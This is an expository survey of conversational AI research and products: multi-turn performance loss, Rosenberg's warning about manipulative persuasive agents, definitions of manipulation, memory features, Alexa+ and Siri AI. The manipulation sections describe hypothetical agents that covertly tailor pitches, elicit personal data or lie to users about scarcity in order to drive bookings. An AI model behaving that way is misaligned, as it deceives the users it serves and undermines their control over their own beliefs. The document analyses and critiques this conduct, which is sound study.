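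The researchers did not test ordinary Alexa on the same conversations, so the 81% figure has no direct comparison. An older skill might also have coped with some of the misheard sentences. The researchers counted a request as understood if ChatGPT identified what the person wanted, even if its answer was wrong.

Alexa allowed a skill only eight seconds to respond, so if ChatGPT took more than six, the skill made small talk, for example by asking about plans for the weekend. This happened in 52 turns. Mahmood and colleagues report that people often answered in full, although the question served only to cover a delay. DOCTOR's questions in the 1960s also got people to talk about themselves, even though nothing depended on their answers.

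ChatGPT also repeated itself. The system prompt included instructions not to repeat medical warnings and to stay under 100 words, but ChatGPT often followed neither instruction. One participant complained that it did not seem to remember what it had already said, even though every request to the model included the conversation history.

### Lost in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same tasks either in one message or spread over several. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces called shards. One instruction is a math problem about how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the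 other facts one turn at a time.

Another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers also presented all the pieces as a list in a single message, to check that splitting the instruction had not lost any information. They ran each version ten times on each of 15 models, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, are typical (all scores are out of 100):

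| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Issuing software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Arithmetic problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarizing documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Performance fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks when the pieces came over several turns. When the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The size of the context window can't explain it for most of these tasks either, because five short messages fill only a tiny part of it.

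The models became less consistent as well as less able. Their best runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Minimizing the randomness in the models' word choices did not fix the inconsistency, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

In the snowball sum, the model can answer "three hours" once it has the hourly rate and the target. If the user then mentions the melting, the correct answer becomes five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. The model has to discard its earlier answer, which is now part of the text it is working from. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and relied on their own previous attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little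 to those between. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, and their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

In an additional experiment, the user restated all the facts in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the restatement, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The latest message contained all the facts in both cases, so the earlier conversation itself lowered the score. The researchers therefore advise users who are stuck to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to start a new conversation with the result.

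These were simulations, and real users rarely reveal exactly one fact per turn. But in a smaller experiment, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable. The researchers think models do worse in real conversations, since the simulated user never changed its mind and always supplied everything the model needed. The type of task also matters. Neither model got worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because new sentences don't change the translation of the old ones. A request like "Make it eight" is harder, since a new time can change which restaurants have a table.

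### Results from 2026

The study won an award at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge concerns that its models are dated but consider its conclusions still relevant. They suggest that the problem arises because most training data consists of plain text or single exchanges, while people use the models in conversations.

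Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% drop, compared with 39% before. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *TurnWise* (2026), which uses a different test, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in a single turn.

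Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on the six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 when the instruction came in pieces, and the much older GPT-4o's fell by 0.193. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's, so being good at single requests does not guarantee being good at conversations. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

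Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the problem. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average gain was only 0.027. Removing the old replies helped a lot with software commands but made code worse, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

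Some of those failures might have become successes on any second attempt. To check, the researchers reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, both with and without its old replies. The model did much better without them. The researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, so the gain would not necessarily be as large in general, but the result is good evidence that a model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse.

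The user's words can also mislead a model. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models on medical dialogues in which the models had first declined to answer. When the user then suggested an answer, some models accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones.

Looking up documents doesn't remove the problem. Handa and Azad simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models answered questions with the help of a search system, and the quality of the answers fell by an average of 11.7% when the question came in pieces. Part of the loss came from the search, because a reworded question found different documents. But even when the searches had found every necessary passage, answers over several turns scored 11.6 points lower out of 100 than answers to the complete question. This gap may not mean that the models misused the passages,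 because in Handa and Azad's formula the model gets only the current turn's documents, so a passage found two turns earlier may no longer have been available to it.

The loss also varies widely between models. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average in the same experiment, although its results varied more from run to run. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well agents keep using earlier evidence as a conversation changes. GPT-5's retention score was 94%, compared with 74% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

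Researchers disagree about what the models lack. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants from an incomplete message. A training experiment by Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, supports the claim that the models are capable enough. They gave one copy of each model the whole task at once and another copy the task in pieces, and trained the second to behave like the first. Small models trained this way reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance without help from any stronger model. Models of that size, at least, therefore already had most of the ability, but ordinary training had not taught them to use it in a conversation.

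## The argument of 2023 that conversation is a new channel for manipulation

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg (2023) warned in *The Manipulation Problem* that language models were already good enough at conversation to be dangerous. Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI, wrote the paper for a workshop in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. He predicted that businesses and governments would soon use conversational agents to sell products, spread misinformation and trick people into revealing sensitive data. He saw this as a threat to epistemic agency, a person's control over their own beliefs.

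Social media campaigns already aimed different messages at different groups. Rosenberg thought that ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA added something new because they could interact continuously with one person, track the changing context and ask "probing questions". His source was an opinion piece by Chatterjee and Dethlefs, *This new conversational AI model can be your friend, philosopher, and guide*. The description overstated how often ChatGPT asked questions. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that the model should ideally ask about an ambiguous request but usually guessed what the user meant.

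The paper also conflates two kinds of question. The probing questions in that description are clarifying questions, which help the agent find out what the user wants. The warning about sensitive data concerns elicitation, which is questioning that serves the purposes of whoever runs the agent. Asking a diner which Friday they mean does not show that an agent could get them to reveal their salary.

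### The loop and the thermostat

The argument centers on a loop in which the agent tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics to be more persuasive, and repeats. Rosenberg remarks that people usually just call this a conversation, and that good salespeople do it all the time.

He explains the loop with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal by measuring and correcting it. His example is a thermostat.

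| Part | Heating a house | Influencing a user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The temperature the owner sets | What a sponsor or government wants the user to buy or believe |
| Sensor | A thermometer | Software that interprets the user's words, and perhaps their voice and face |
| Controller | The thermostat, which turns the heat up or down | The agent, which changes its arguments |
| System | The house | The user |

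A thermostat set to 20°C turns on the heat when the room is at 18°C and keeps comparing the two temperatures until they match. Suppose a carmaker pays for an agent that sells its new model in a similar way. The agent praises the engine, and the user replies that petrol costs too much. The user is not yet close to buying, so the agent switches to fuel economy. When the user asks how far the car goes on a full tank, the agent stays with that subject.

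The comparison with a thermostat shows that the sponsor sets the goal and the user is in the position of the house. But the agent's job is much harder than the thermostat's. Heat always warms a house, whereas an argument can put a person off, and the person can end the conversation. A thermometer measures temperature directly, while an agent has to infer beliefs from what people say, and people are often polite about things they don't intend to buy.

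The dialogue systems of around 2010, which kept updating their probabilities for what the user wanted, are a closer match for a persuasive agent. Such an agent would have to estimate what might sway the user, and it would be rewarded for sales instead of completed bookings. A sale is a clearer signal than the polite answers that Young and colleagues distrusted, but it happens at most once in a conversation, so it shows little about which remark worked.

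Rosenberg expected agents to use more than a user's words. Platforms would probably know the user's interests, values and background before the conversation began. They would analyse tone of voice and use webcams to follow facial expressions, eye movements and even pupil size. They would also record which approach, such as facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities, worked best on each person, and use it again next time.

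### Four claims

The argument depends on four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. Agents can draw out personal data. To test this, researchers can compare what people disclose to an agent built for the purpose with what they tell an ordinary one.
2. Knowing the user makes persuasion stronger. This calls for one agent that argues the same case with and without facts about the person.
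3. Adjusting to reactions in real time makes persuasion stronger still. The right comparison is with equally good arguments that stay the same whatever the user replies.
4. Users will not notice. People would have to say, after a conversation, whether the agent was trying to influence them and in which direction.

If agents can get people to reveal personal data but the data doesn't help the agents persuade them, the harm is to privacy. If conversation persuades people mainly by giving them more information, it should work just as well when the agent knows nothing about them.

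### Objections and replies

Some people considered ChatGPT safe because it mainly used text. Rosenberg replies that the industry was already moving to natural voices and lifelike faces. He was right about voices, but his reply concedes too much, because the four-step loop doesn't require a voice or a face. A typed "I can't afford it" also reveals a user's hesitation, and both Weizenbaum's secretary and Andrei Yershov confided in programs that communicated only in text.

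Another objection is that human salespeople already read emotions and adjust their tactics. Rosenberg answers that software can detect fleeting expressions, changes in facial blood flow and pupil movements that people miss. Even if so, reading a customer's face better may not increase sales, and he cites no experiment that connects the two. His stronger point is that a platform could accumulate years of records on what persuades one person, while a salesperson usually has to assess each new customer from scratch.

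Rosenberg answers the objection that machines would be less skilled than people by arguing that companies would probably train them in sales tactics and psychology. He also points to DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned to bluff human players in the board game Stratego. This is weak evidence, because Stratego has fixed rules, a definite winner and no conversation. His conclusion has better support from later experiments, cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), in which language models persuaded people more effectively than political consultants and humans with a financial incentive to persuade.

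### Forecasts, and a patent application

Rosenberg's paper reports no original experiment. ChatGPT, LaMDA and research on reading emotions from faces already existed in April 2023. The hidden sponsors, use of webcams and training in sales psychology were forecasts, and Rosenberg mostly worded them that way, with phrases such as "likely to". Eight of the paper's 25 references are to his own writings.

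Some practical experience supported the general worry. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, the former head of Cognea, which supplied a platform for building chatbots, writes that watching tens of millions of conversations made the immediate risks clear. But an insider's impression can't separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of adjusting to the user's replies.

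Rosenberg had once designed a persuasive agent himself. His 2023 paper cites a patent application he first filed in June 2005, though only as a reference for what conversational AI is. The full version, Rosenberg (2006), *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising*, proposes a way to keep people from skipping advertisements. A talking character would discuss a product with the user, who would earn credits towards films or television programmes by taking part. Some versions would give more credits for longer answers to the character's questions.

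The character would ask questions to tailor its pitch. The software could keep a profile of the user's income, political affiliation, known medical conditions and temperament. It might stress a car's air conditioning to someone in Florida and its handling in snow to someone in Canada. It could record which voice, appearance or "conversing strategy" kept the user talking longest, and use it more often. It could also use a camera to check whether the user smiled at a joke.

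The questions, the profile and the adjustment to reactions were therefore all in a design 17 years older than ChatGPT. The application describes no trial with users, so it is evidence that someone saw a business in such conversations, but not that they work. It also differs from the later warning in that the user would know that the conversation was an advertisement, could see the likely reward in advance in some versions, and could leave at any time. Rosenberg has since turned against the idea even with disclosure, suggesting in a January 2026 essay that outlawing conversational advertising entirely would be better than requiring agents to name their sponsors (Rosenberg, 2026).

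### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Rosenberg defines the manipulation problem as a system manipulating a user in real time, which leaves "manipulate" unexplained. His four steps don't explain it either, because a tutor who explains fractions, sees that the pupil is puzzled and tries a different explanation follows the same steps.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws four criteria for manipulation from earlier definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if it behaves as if it were reasoning or planning towards an objective, whether or not it has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Under one definition the paper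 discusses, a system harms a person if they would have been better off overall had it not acted.

An agent can meet some of these criteria without meeting others. Suppose a restaurant chain's agent tells a diner that only two tables are left on Friday, when there are 20, and the diner hurriedly books one. The diner's false belief is the same whatever led the agent to say this. If the chain put the line in the system prompt, the intent is the chain's, and the agent's intent doesn't need to be established. But the chain may only have rewarded the agent for bookings during training, and the agent may have picked up the line because it worked. In that case there was an incentive, but no person planned the lie, and it is unclear whether the agent did. Or the agent may have copied the phrase from sales pages in its training data, without any reward for bookings.

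Rosenberg warns about agents with a sponsor, like the one that follows the chain's instruction. Carroll and colleagues concentrate on manipulation that no designer intended, and they see problems with defining manipulation either with or without intent. If the definition includes intent, researchers have to measure it. One proposal is that a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. But it is hard to establish what a language model foresees, because any model of the world it has is implicit in its network. If the definition leaves intent out, it includes accidents. For example, a system trying out actions during training might take one that is covert, harmful and rewarded, and never do it again.

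A system's incentives can't take the place of intent, because it may never act on them. Harm involves value judgements. For example, making organ donation the default exploits people's reluctance to change a form, but it also greatly increases the number of registered donors, which many people would consider a benefit.

Carroll and colleagues come closest to treating covertness as essential to manipulation. They call influence persuasion when people know about it and agree to it, and coercion when people know about it but do not agree. Coercion works by leaving people only one acceptable option. This distinction leaves open what a user has to be unaware of. Someone may know that they are talking to a machine but not that it has a sponsor, or know about the sponsor but not why the agent asked about their children.

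Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" broadly to mean changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them. They treat manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion relies on evidence and sound reasons and is open about its goals. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs, but manipulation can also rely on the truth. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone tells a friend about real recent crashes to keep them from boarding a plane.

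What counts as manipulation remains disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is difficult to separate from legitimate influence. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, cites Carroll and colleagues for a definition of manipulation as "strategic" and serving the manipulator's "predefined goals". That definition assumes intent, which Carroll and colleagues had left open.

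Akbulut and colleagues separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change, so they don't have to settle the question of intent. They argue that a manipulative tactic wrongs the person even if it fails, because it is an attempt to subvert their reasoning. In their experiments, the models' use of such tactics did not consistently predict success.

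By these definitions, Rosenberg's claims about knowing the user and adjusting to reactions apply to every kind of persuasion, including a tutor's. The influence would count as manipulative mainly because, he claims, users will not notice it.

### The restatement of 2025

In a 2025 article for VentureBeat, Rosenberg finally connected the agent's questions to its persuasive power. He predicted that agents would "conversationally probe us" to learn our temperaments and desires, and use the answers to sell us things or mislead us. He compared this to Pac-Man with the roles reversed, since players in the 1980s learned the ghosts' habits to outwit them and agents would now study the players. He also argued that DeepSeek-R1, a then newly released Chinese model, had made such agents much cheaper to run, and he expected them to become a new form of targeted media before the end of 2025.

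A book chapter from the same year, later posted online as Rosenberg (2026), *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, uses the thermostat analogy again, this time with smart glasses as the sensors. In one scene, a man in a coffeehouse overhears a couple at the next table praising their new car. The couple exist only in his glasses. He is part of the feedback loop without speaking, because the glasses track his gaze and pupils, and the couple talk more about performance when he pays more attention to remarks about the engine.

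The chapter also lists seven advantages that an agent could have over a person. Most develop points from the 2023 paper, such as the agent's knowledge of the user and its training in persuasion. The earlier paper barely covered another advantage, information, which is an agent's ability to produce more facts than anyone could check during a conversation. This advantage doesn't depend on knowing anything about the user. Akbulut and colleagues review later experiments, including a large study which found that the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more than personalization. But another study in their review found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

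## Memory between conversations and the rebuilding of Alexa and Siri, 2024 to 2026

When Rosenberg predicted in April 2023 that agents would know their users before a conversation began, ChatGPT started every new chat with no record of earlier ones. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out Smarter ChatGPT Memory With Dreaming* (2026). In February 2025 Amazon announced a version of Alexa built on language models, and in June 2026 Apple announced a similar Siri. These assistants could also learn about their users from years of Amazon purchases and messages kept on iPhones.

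### How an agent remembers a nut allergy

Persistent memory consists of facts about a user that software keeps after a conversation ends for use in later ones. The software has to store these facts outside the language model and add them to the model's input.

ChatGPT and Claude can both save facts about a user, either on request or on their own. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT for a birthday cake recipe and mentions that he can't eat nuts. To remember this, ChatGPT has to pick it out of a conversation about cake. He could ask it to remember, but it can also save details on its own if they seem useful, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude picks up some facts automatically over time, while a request such as "remember that I work in higher education" takes effect at once, according to a guide from Syracuse University.

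Companies also limit what their agents save. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a separate setting for sensitive topics. If Anthropic classes an allergy as sensitive, Claude saves it only if the man has turned this setting on, and shows him a notice when it does. Claude does not save criminal history, immigration status or government identification numbers under either setting.

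Next, the software has to store the fact. One way is a list of short entries, such as "Can't eat nuts", which stay the same until someone changes them. ChatGPT's original saved memories worked like this. According to mythos.one, an unofficial guide, Claude now writes and updates individual entries during a chat and keeps a separate memory for each project. Another way is a summary that the software rewrites as it receives more information. OpenAI introduced a background process for this, called "dreaming", in 2025 and released a new version in June 2026. It combines information from many conversations, so it might merge the allergy with the man's interest in baking, or leave the allergy out. OpenAI therefore advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

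In June, the man starts a new chat and asks what food to pack for a long walk. The software could add a short summary of his life to every conversation, but years of chats would not fit. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for earlier information only when it is likely to improve the reply. A common way to search is to turn the request and each stored entry into lists of numbers, as Amazon's researchers did with the contents of slots, and calculate how similar they are:

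$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so large numbers alone don't produce a high score. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple meaning, but suppose there are only three, for food, health and the outdoors, and the question about the walk is (0.8, 0, 0.6).

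| Stored entry | Food | Health | Outdoors | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Thai food | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Goes hiking in Wales | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Can't eat nuts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |

If the software supplies only the two best matches, the model receives the facts about Thai food and hiking but not the allergy, and may well recommend cold peanut noodles. The formula measures how close two subjects are but not how much harm a missing fact could do, so a careful developer would supply health information whenever the subject is food.

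Finally, the software places the entries in the model's input, usually before the user's message. In the notation of the earlier formula for a conversation, the first reply becomes

$$\text{first reply} = f(m, u_1)$$

where $m$ is the remembered text and $u_1$ is the question about the walk. The model reads "Can't eat nuts" as it reads everything else, and can suggest pumpkin seeds without the man having mentioned nuts since March. He sees only the reply. ChatGPT may list the chats or files it drew on underneath, but OpenAI warns that this list can be incomplete.

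Because $m$ is a separate piece of text, researchers can remove it to test Rosenberg's claim that knowing the user makes an agent more persuasive.

### Memories that are out of date or out of place

In September, new tests show that the man can eat almonds after all. ChatGPT's list of saved entries still includes an instruction to avoid all nuts, and if he mentions the result, the list may then contain both statements. The technology news site Thurrott (2026) reports that ChatGPT's saved memories often became stale and could contradict each other. Some entries become wrong just because time passes. OpenAI (2026) gives the example of a note that a user is planning a party for next Saturday, which is out of date once that Saturday has passed.

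OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts into later chats, follows stated preferences and keeps its memory current. AESOP Academy (2026) reports that in the company's own evaluations, factual recall rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one. The new system still failed about one time in six, which is too often for anyone to rely on it to remember a serious allergy. Recall scores also don't measure how often ChatGPT brings up a fact at the wrong moment.

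The man might use ChatGPT to plan a dinner for clients and get a menu that leaves out nuts without explanation, or a draft email that tells people about an allergy he has never mentioned to them. The information can also leave the conversation, since OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered dietary preferences to word a web search for restaurants.

Users can limit what an assistant carries from one conversation to another. ChatGPT's project-only memory stops facts from moving into or out of a project. Its temporary chats never add to memory, but they can draw on existing memories unless the user chooses an unpersonalized chat before starting. Anthropic's incognito chats stay out of the user's history, and Claude doesn't search them later, but on a company account the employer's standard data exports include them.

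Deleting the allergy is harder than adding it was, because ChatGPT may have the fact in several places:

| What the man does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | The original chat, though ChatGPT should refer to the allergy less |
| Deletes the March chat | Any separate saved memory |
| Deletes the saved memory | The March chat and any later mentions |
| Turns memory off | All past chats, which ChatGPT can draw on if he turns memory back on |

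To remove the fact completely, he has to delete the saved memory, the chat where he first mentioned it and every other copy, including those in files, the memory summary and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Even with memory off, the company may make limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations.

He may also have made a copy elsewhere. Anthropic supplies a prompt that people can give to another assistant to get everything it remembers and import it into Claude. New users then don't have to explain everything again, but correcting the allergy in one service does not correct it in the other.

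Google gave Gemini a memory of past chats in 2025, so the three best-known conversational agents all had one by the time Apple announced its new Siri.

### Alexa+

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT, which could already converse well. Amazon, by contrast, had an assistant that could operate lamps, speakers and thermostats but could barely hold a conversation. It announced Alexa+ in February 2025, when more than 600 million Alexa devices were in use (Amazon, 2025).

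To switch on a lamp, a language model has to call an API, a connection through which one program can give instructions to another. Amazon's engineers therefore grouped APIs, other software and written instructions into what the company calls "experts", each for a particular kind of task, such as controlling a smart home or making reservations. Experts differ from skills in that users don't have to name them and a single request can involve several.

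Suppose someone tells Alexa, "Book lunch at my favourite restaurant on Friday and tell Sam." A router chooses a language model for the request from a set that includes Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon says the router has to balance speed and accuracy, because customers expect Alexa to be fast but faster replies can be less accurate. The chosen model then identifies "my favourite restaurant" as Luigi's, calls a booking service such as OpenTable, and texts Sam the confirmed time.

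The functions for booking a table and sending a message still have inputs to fill, much like the intents and slots of the old Alexa. But developers don't have to anticipate that someone will want to do both, or write sample sentences for the combination. For businesses without a suitable API, Amazon planned to have Alexa+ use websites as a person would. In Amazon's example, Alexa+ finds someone to repair an oven, arranges the visit and reports back to the customer, all without supervision.

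Amazon acknowledges that the language models behind this flexibility can give different answers to the same question and sometimes make things up. Households will tolerate this less when the assistant is controlling a door lock than when it is chatting. Amazon says it built new systems to base answers on reliable information, including news from the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets.

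Amazon gave up much of its control over what Alexa says, as the assistant's replies to marriage proposals show. More than a million people had proposed to Alexa by 2017, and a team of comedy writers had written its refusals. In Association for Advancing Automation's *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice president in charge of Alexa, says that more than 70 models now power the assistant and that his staff can only influence what it says through training. When the interviewer proposed, Alexa+ declined with a joke about short-circuiting during the vows.

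A customer can tell Alexa+ that their daughter is vegetarian and their partner can't eat gluten, and it can use these facts when they ask for a recipe. It also infers preferences from patterns in what people do and occasionally asks them to confirm one. It starts with the data Amazon already has, including a customer's purchases, music, videos, delivery addresses and usual ways of paying. Customers can add emails, photos and documents.

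Amazon had already used commands to the older Alexa to label customers for advertising. Amazon says Alexa+ also tailors its replies to them. A retailer now runs an assistant that has a customer's purchase history and can talk about it, though this doesn't show that the replies are more persuasive.

By July 2026, anyone in the United States or Canada could use Alexa+, and eight other countries had early access. It costs $19.99 a month but is free for Amazon Prime members.

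According to Rausch, music listening rose by 25% among people who moved from Alexa to Alexa+. He thinks this is because they could explore an artist's career in conversation and have Alexa+ make playlists on the spot. This is Amazon's own figure, and without a similar group who kept the old Alexa, it is hard to tell whether the rise came from conversation or from the novelty of a new product. The figure also doesn't measure whether the assistant has become better at other tasks.

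### Siri AI

Apple also had years of personal information to use, but much of it was on customers' own devices. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on June 8 as an entirely new version of its assistant, two years after first promising something similar. Its main new source of information is what Apple calls "personal context", which includes the user's messages, emails and photos.

ChatGPT's memory has to pick out a fact and save it before ChatGPT can use it later, whereas Siri AI can search the original messages. If a friend texts the user "remember I can't have nuts", Siri AI may find the message when the user asks what to bring to dinner, even though the friend may have meant to tell only the user. Third-party apps can make their contents searchable too.

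Siri AI can also use whatever is on the screen. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) describes opening an email about a holiday booking and asking about transport from the airport. Siri found a group chat message where a friend had confirmed that the resort's transfer was free. Persaud then had Siri open a message to check that the friend had booked it. With a command-response assistant, Persaud would have had to name the resort, the friend and probably the app.

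Apple tries to give the assistant this information without getting access to it. An index on the device lets Siri find relevant messages, and a program called the system orchestrator connects the index to the language models and to the actions that apps offer. Smaller models run on the device. When a request needs a larger model, the device sends it to Apple's servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that these servers don't store personal data or let anyone, including Apple, see it, and that outside experts can verify this.

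Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models to train the models behind Siri AI. Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, adds that the model on Apple's servers uses Gemini's technology but is not the same as Gemini. Using Siri AI therefore does not mean sending messages to Google's chatbot.

These protections limit who can see the data, but not what an assistant can do with it during a conversation. An agent running entirely on a phone could still use a friend's message to make an argument more convincing. Apple has described no such use, and its examples for Siri AI are mostly about finding things. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* observes that Apple was focusing on gathering information while its rivals had moved on to agents that could write code and do office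 work.

Apple released Siri AI to the public with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, but still labelled it a beta. It worked only in English at first. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reports that French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish followed in October. On the iPhone, it needs a 15 Pro or newer. It isn't available in China, where Apple says it is working through regulatory requirements.

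In the European Union, people can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone or iPad. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. Apple says that regulators rejected all of its proposals for supporting other companies' assistants safely. Van Genabith (2026) reports in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way to put pressure on the European Commission. In October, Gurman estimated that it would last about five more months at best.

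### Siri AI against Gemini

Google was also replacing its command-response assistant. In March 2025 it announced that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on most phones. It began offering Gemini on home speakers that October, and later extended the phone changeover into 2026.

Bhutani gave Siri AI and Gemini the same task in June 2026, using a test version of Siri AI for developers. Each had to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended by text, check whether it was open at the weekend and help arrange lunch. Siri found the message, looked up the opening hours online and, after a follow-up request, wrote an email ready to send. Gemini did not find the message, even though Bhutani had given it access, and then failed to find a test invitation by email. It got the opening hours right, but the whole exchange took five minutes.

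This was one errand on one person's phone, but it suggests that access to the right records can matter more than the strength of the language model. Viticci (2026) reached a similar view in *iOS and iPadOS 27* after using Siri AI for a summer. Viticci considers its models clearly weaker than the competition and would not replace ChatGPT with it for anything beyond simple factual questions, but still called it "a breath of fresh air". Siri AI is already on the phone and can search the owner's personal information and act inside apps.

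Siri's access to apps has gaps. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* reports that Siri found delivery updates in Apple's Mail app but not in the Gmail app. If someone's important messages are in an app where Siri doesn't find them, it has much less context, and the user may not realize why its answers are worse.

### Timers, lights and shopping lists

Some people found that the new Siri was worse at the simple commands that had suited the old assistants best, such as setting a timer. In *Siri is broken*, the blogger davep (2026) describes using Siri mainly to set timers and reminders by speaking into a watch. Those requests had been almost instant, but after the update they took about 20 seconds when they worked, and more often they failed.

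The language model may not be the only cause. Siri sometimes told davep that the main device was unavailable, and Apple says a watch can use Siri AI only with a compatible iPhone nearby. A watch that used to process a request alone may now have to reach a phone first. Engadget's writer, however, found the new Siri in the preview a quick way to control timers, stopwatches and alarms.

Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, collected other complaints from Reddit in November. People reported that Siri failed to turn on lights, to read messages aloud on a locked phone or to understand certain accents. One shopper asked Siri to cross items off a grocery list, which it did correctly, and then to read out the remaining items. The shopper discovered at home that Siri had left some out, and it gave the same incomplete answer in repeated tests.

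Half a grocery list is a more troublesome failure than a timer that doesn't start, because it sounds like a complete answer and the user may not know to try again. Naik and colleagues' network for the old Alexa made the same kind of mistake when it carried over the wrong city, and a fluent language model can make such mistakes on many more subjects.

Persaud also found that Siri sometimes showed it was listening but never replied to the question. It also tended to answer from the iPhone when Persaud was speaking to the watch. The old Siri had the same problem, and Gemini handled it better on Google's devices.

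All of this is anecdotal, and people with a broken timer have more reason to post than people with a working one. The most systematic trial was more favourable. The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed, according to *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026). But trying 125 different requests once each tests an assistant's range, while davep wanted the same timer to work every day. Siri AI could easily have improved in range while becoming less reliable.

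Apple lets people return to the older version of Siri by turning Siri off and on again in the settings and choosing Siri Classic. The company has also kept changing the new version, and Stinson reports that the iOS 27.2 update improved its memory of preferences and past conversations.

### Listening while speaking

Another difficulty with speech is knowing when someone has finished. Voice systems have usually waited for a silence of a certain length. If the wait is too short, the assistant interrupts people who pause to think, and if it is too long, every reply feels slow.

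OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-Live, which it released for ChatGPT's voice mode on July 8, 2026. According to The Batch's *AI Overviews Land Google In Hot Water*, the model processes incoming sound while it speaks. Many times a second, it determines whether to talk, listen, wait, interrupt, or give a short acknowledgment such as "hmm", so a pause no longer has to end the user's turn.

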